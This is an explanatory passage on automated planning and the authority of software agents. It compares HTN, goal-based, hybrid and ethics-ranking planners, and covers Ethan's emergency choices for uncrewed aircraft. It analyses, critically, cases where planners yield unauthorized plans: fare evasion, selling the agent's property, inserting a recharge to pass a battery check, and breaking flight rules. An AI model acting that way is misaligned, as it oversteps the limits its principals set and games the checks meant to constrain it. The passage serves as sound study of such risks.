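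A declaration about one condition doesn't control how the agent achieves others. Suppose the agent has a watch to sell but no money, and the designer has declared the methods complete for At(SF). The planner chooses Travel and then Gobybus, finds that buying a ticket requires money, and looks for a way to get some. No method includes selling the watch, but the declaration for At(SF) doesn't exclude it. To exclude the sale, the designer would have to make a separate declaration about have(money).

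Similarly, the rule about abstract tasks guarantees payment of the fare only when the agent's goal is to arrive somewhere. If the principal wants the agent on the bus so it can hand something to a passenger, the goal is In(bus). Gobybus doesn't list In(bus) among its effects, so the planner can choose the boarding action alone, and the agent gets on without a ticket.

### Adding steps to a written task

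In ordinary HTN planning, every action has to come from a method. Geier and Bercher relaxed this requirement in 2011 by letting the planner insert other actions, and Xiao and colleagues extended their approach. With insertion allowed, a plan is a solution if the agent can execute it and the planner can produce it by decomposing the initial task and then inserting actions. The planner still has to decompose every compound task, so it can't leave out any of the written steps.

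In an example from Xiao and colleagues, a traveler has to go to the center of Melbourne, and the only method is to fly to Melbourne. The flight ends at the airport, but a constraint on the task requires the traveler to be in the center afterward. The planner has an action for taking a taxi, but no method includes it, so an ordinary HTN planner finds no plan. With task insertion, the planner adds a taxi ride after the flight. If the traveler were a human assistant, implied authority would probably cover the taxi, because it is an ordinary way to finish the trip.

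Task insertion also makes HTN planning decidable, which it otherwise is not. Xiao and colleagues prove that a planner with task insertion never needs to let a task reappear inside its own decomposition. In the earlier translation of classical planning, for example, one method replaces Act with hitchhiking followed by Act again, and another replaces Act with a dummy step. Instead of applying the first method repeatedly, the planner can use the dummy step immediately and insert whatever actions it needs. Without such repetition, there are finitely many decompositions to try, and filling in the missing actions is a classical planning problem with finitely many states. The search can still take an extremely long time in the worst case.

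With task insertion, however, the methods lose much of their power to exclude plans. An HTN method could require an agent to knock on a door exactly three times, but the planner can add a fourth knock. The plan in which the agent buys ten bus tickets becomes a solution again, because the nine extra purchases count as insertions. The planner can also have the agent sell its watch before a bus journey. Hitchhiking to San Francisco is still not a solution to the task Travel, because the agent has to complete one of the written journeys.

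Inserted actions can also defeat the purpose of a written task. Suppose a designer writes one method for connecting a DVD player to a television and another for connecting a satellite receiver, and each method plugs a cable into the television. The principal assigns both tasks, but the television has only one socket. Without task insertion, the planner can't find a plan, because the first cable blocks the second. With task insertion, the agent can plug in the DVD player, unplug it, and plug in the receiver. It has carried out every step of both methods, but the DVD player is no longer connected. The methods alone can't rule this out, but a condition on the final state could.

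Task insertion can get around a method's constraints in the same way. In an example from Erol and colleagues, a constraint lets the agent drive to New York only if it already has a license. If the domain includes driving lessons and a test, a planner with task insertion could add them at the start of the plan, so the agent would have a license by the time the constraint applied.

Xiao and colleagues give a similar example with a robot that must always keep 10% of its battery for emergencies. It has to clean a room by cleaning the floor and then the table, but cleaning the floor takes the full battery. A designer might add a check between the two jobs to enforce the reserve. The planner can then insert a recharge just before the check, so the robot passes even though its battery was below 10% after it cleaned the floor.

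To prevent this, Xiao and colleagues add *state constraints*, written (t, φ, t′), which require the condition φ to hold in every state from the end of task t to the start of task t′. For example, if t is cleaning the floor, t′ is cleaning the table and φ is having more than 10% of the battery left, a recharge between the two tasks comes too late, and the problem has no solution. The designer can therefore let the planner add actions and still protect particular conditions, but has to identify those conditions in advance. Xiao and colleagues prove that adding these constraints doesn't put planning into a harder complexity class.

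### Methods as suggestions

Other planners attach methods to goals instead of tasks. *A Hierarchical Goal-Based Formalism and Algorithm for Single-Agent Planning* (Shivashankar, Kuter and colleagues, 2012) presents one such planner, GDP, in which a method lists subgoals for the agent to achieve in order. A bus method for the travel domain could list In(bus), have(busticket) and At(SF).

GDP can also use actions that no method mentions, as long as they are relevant to the assigned goal or to a subgoal from a method. An action is relevant if it achieves at least part of the goal and makes no part of it false. Hitchhiking achieves At(SF), so GDP accepts it even if the designer has written a bus method. Boarding the bus doesn't achieve At(SF), so GDP can use it only through the bus method, which also requires a ticket.

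A later planner removes this restriction. Shivashankar, Alford and colleagues, in *The GoDeL Planning System*, define a solution without mentioning methods at all. For a single goal, their definition is the same as in classical planning. GoDeL takes a goal that it can work on next and tries the following in order:

1. Apply a method or an action that is relevant to the goal.
2. Work out the landmarks, and adopt as subgoals those that a written method could help achieve.
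3. Try any action that the agent can take, and continue from the resulting state.

The last step, *action chaining*, guarantees that GoDeL will find a plan whenever one exists, even with no methods. Suppose the designer deletes hitchhiking from the travel domain and the agent has no money. Every remaining plan involves riding without a ticket, so GoDeL will return such a plan even though it departs from the written bus method. Shivashankar and colleagues describe methods as "suggestions" rather than requirements, and write that the amount of knowledge in them affects only how fast the planner finds a solution.

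GoDeL was tested with three sets of methods in each of three domains. In Logistics, a delivery domain, the complete set had methods for moving packages within a city, between airports, and between cities. The moderate set left out the method for moves between cities, and the smallest set covered only moves within a city. One of the other domains involved stacking blocks, and the other, Depots, combined stacking with delivery. The table gives the average share of each plan that GoDeL found by action chaining.

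| Domain | Complete methods | Moderate set | Smallest set |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logistics | 0% | 0% | 66% |
| Blocks World | 9% | 48% | 59% |
| Depots | 8% | 59% | 75% |

GoDeL could plan with missing methods, but not always well. In Logistics, planning with the smallest method set took nearly ten times as long as with the complete set, and the plans were nearly twice as long. The search behind action chaining was simple and often couldn't recover from a bad choice. Written methods still helped greatly on large problems. In Depots, GoDeL with the complete set solved every problem, while LAMA, which had no methods, solved none with 24 packages or more.

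In Logistics, the method deleted to make the moderate set specified that a package should go to the airport in its own city, then to the airport in the other city, then to its destination. GoDeL inferred the airport subgoals, because every plan has to achieve them, and used the remaining methods to move the package. Its plans were about as long as before the deletion and took about the same time to produce. If a subgoal were authorized by being written in a method, deleting the method would make taking a package to the airport unauthorized, even though the package still has to go there and the principal still wants it delivered.

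The planners in this section differ in how they handle an agent that has a watch but no money. The next table shows which plans each planner accepts in the travel domain when an action for selling the watch is added.

| Planner | Hitchhike | Ride the bus without a ticket | Sell the watch and buy a bus ticket |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary HTN planner | No | No | No |
| Kambhampati and colleagues, methods complete for At(SF) | No | No | Yes |
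| Kambhampati and colleagues, no declaration | Yes | No | Yes |
| HTN planner with task insertion | No | No | Yes |
| GDP, with the bus method above | Yes | No | No |
| GoDeL | Yes | Yes | Yes |

GDP rejects the sale because having money isn't part of the goal or a subgoal in the bus method. The designer of that method probably never thought about watches, so the rejection isn't evidence of a decision to protect the agent's property. The planners in all six rows could use the same written knowledge about buses, so a principal who knew only what was written couldn't tell which plans the agent might follow.

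### Building new plans from written tasks

Search can also combine whole tasks from a plan library. De Silva and colleagues propose this for BDI agents that run out of written plans. The agent searches for a *hybrid plan*, whose steps may be actions or compound tasks, and uses its library to carry out the compound ones. A hybrid plan preserves some of what the designer wrote, lets the agent recover from failures in the usual way, and is shorter for a person to read.

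In their example of the Mars rover, the rover turns to search because a written plan has failed. With r2 and r3 as the two soil locations, search finds this hybrid plan:

1. Navigate to r2.
2. Do a soil experiment at r2.
3. Navigate to r3.
4. Do a soil experiment at r3.

Nobody wrote this sequence, but every step is a written task. When the rover decomposes the tasks, it ends up with 18 actions, two of which are the needless disconnection and reconnection between the experiments. The revised plan, without these two actions, has eight steps:

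1. Navigate to r2.
2. Obtain soil results at r2.
3. Connect to the lander.
4. Send the results from r2.
5. Navigate to r3.
6. Obtain soil results at r3.
7. Send the results from r3.
8. Disconnect.

This plan has 16 actions. Navigating and obtaining soil results are still compound tasks, so if the rover has trouble picking up a sample, it can use any other written method for obtaining results. The soil experiment is no longer a single task, and the rover no longer follows the designer's method for sending results. A plan made up only of actions would also avoid the needless steps, but its 16 steps would have none of the written structure.

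De Silva and colleagues formalize this compromise as an *ideal* hybrid plan, which can produce a sequence of actions with no redundancy, has no step that the agent could leave out, and uses tasks that are as abstract as possible. They prove that an ideal plan exists whenever the problem has a solution, but they don't know a practical way to compute one. Instead, they take a given hybrid plan and search the tree of decompositions it produced for the most abstract set of tasks that yields no redundant actions.

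Their redundancy test checks only whether the agent could still achieve its goal. In the travel domain, suppose the goal is At(SF) and the hybrid plan consists of the single task Gobybus. The procedure would break up Gobybus and keep only boarding and getting out, so the agent would ride without paying the fare that the library includes in the journey.

The rover could have a similar problem. If its goal is only that the lander has the results, the strict test would also remove the final disconnection, which de Silva and colleagues keep in their revised plan. Such a test is most likely to remove steps that concern how an agent does its job. The designer of the travel domain could keep the fare payment in the plan by making a ticket a precondition for getting out, but would have to realize that the test would otherwise remove it.

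### Ranking plans in an emergency

In *Ethical Choice in Unforeseen Circumstances*, Dennis, Fisher and colleagues designed Ethan, a BDI programming language for uncrewed aircraft in situations where the agent has no good plan, written or not. An Ethan agent normally uses its written plans. Dennis and colleagues assume that these are ethical by default, and that formal verification has shown them to comply with the Rules of the Air, which pilots must follow. The agent asks an external planner for new plans only if no written plan applies, or if it has tried the written plans and they haven't worked.

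The planner labels each new plan with the ethical concerns it risks violating, and the agent compares the plans using a ranking of those concerns, where a higher number means a worse violation. In effect, the agent first compares the worst violation in each plan. If those are equally bad, it compares how many violations each plan has at that rank, then moves down to the next rank.

In one scenario, the aircraft is lining up on a runway when its brakes fail. A crewed aircraft is crossing ahead, lights line both sides of the runway, and an airport staff member has wandered onto the area to the right. The planner returns three routes.

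| Route | Concerns at risk, with their ranks | Worst rank |
|---|---|---|
| Turn left | Damaging its own aircraft (1), hitting airport hardware (2) | 2 |
| Turn right | Damaging its own aircraft (1), hitting a person (3) | 3 |
| Continue straight | Hitting a crewed aircraft (4) | 4 |

The agent turns left. It would do so even if turning left put several more concerns of rank 1 or 2 at risk, because the other routes would still have a worse violation. The ranking doesn't account for how likely or how serious a violation would be, so a small chance of brushing against the other aircraft counts the same as a certain collision with it.

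In another scenario, the aircraft is short of fuel and can't find a safe place to land. Landing in a field with people raises a concern of rank 5. Landing on an empty road or in a field with power lines risks damage to critical infrastructure, which has rank 4. The field with power lines also risks a collision with objects on the ground, at rank 3, while the next concern for the road has rank 2, so the agent lands on the road.

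The planners in this 2013 prototype were stand-ins. Dennis and colleagues hard-coded the plans for each scenario because they wanted to study how the agent would choose between plans rather than how a planner would find them. The "generated" plans therefore counted as new only because they weren't in the agent's library when the emergency began.

A planner can choose the least bad plan without having permission to carry it out. Nobody at the airport has given an aircraft without brakes permission to hit the runway lights, but every route is risky, including continuing straight, so it makes sense to have the aircraft choose. An agent without money in Phoenix can stay there. Even if it ranked hitchhiking above riding without a ticket, that ranking alone wouldn't show that its principal wants it to do either. The agent would also need to know when to give up on the goal.

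An agent that leaves the library may also break rules that the written plans were meant to respect. In a third scenario, another aircraft approaches head-on. The agent turns right, as the Rules of the Air require, but the other aircraft stays on a collision course, and the agent has no other written plan. The planner generates a left turn, which violates the right-turn rule, and two other plans that risk worse violations. The agent turns left, and when that also fails, it returns to base.

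Dennis and colleagues point out that people expect human pilots to disregard the Rules of the Air when necessary to save lives. Permission for an uncrewed aircraft to do the same would have to come from aviation authorities or the law, because a designer can't suspend flight rules by writing a ranking. Dennis and colleagues hoped that verifying the agent's choices would help persuade regulators to certify it. A regulator that certified an aircraft together with its ranking might be permitting some plans that nobody had yet written.

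They used a model checker to verify the agent's choices in the scenario with the other aircraft, allowing each plan to succeed or fail. Whenever the agent chose a plan that violated a concern, every other plan it hadn't yet tried violated one at least as serious. Each check took less than half a minute and covered 54 states. In a later article, *Formal verification of ethical choices in autonomous systems*, Dennis, Fisher and colleagues (2016) describe the agent as choosing the most ethical available plan "to the best of its beliefs".

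That qualification matters because the agent relies on the planner's labels. If turning left would endanger a mechanic but the planner doesn't label it that way, the agent may choose that route, and the proof about its choice will still be correct. The planner itself is harder to check. *Practical Challenges in Explicit Ethical Machine Reasoning* (Dennis and Fisher, 2018) describes techniques such as planning and learning as inherently challenging to verify, and Ethan uses them only in exceptional circumstances.

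People can also approve a set of ethical rules without realizing what the rules imply. *Specifying Agent Ethics (Blue Sky Ideas)* (Dennis and Fisher, 2024) gives the example of a smart home that has to evacuate people from a fire at night. The designers gave people's safety a value of 10 and having the lights on a value of −1, because lights use electricity. They also adopted a version of the principle of double effect, which forbids using a bad effect as a means to a good one. People needed the lights on to see their way out, so the lights counted as a bad means to a good end, and the house did not evacuate anyone.

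Each of these rules looks reasonable, and Dennis and Fisher think many people would have approved them without noticing the problem. The designers couldn't agree on a fix, though they now lean toward treating electricity use as a further consequence of having the lights on, so that the bad effect is no longer the means of escape. Dennis and Fisher also recommend checking such systems against specific scenarios, for instance by verifying that the house is evacuated whenever there is a fire, day or night.
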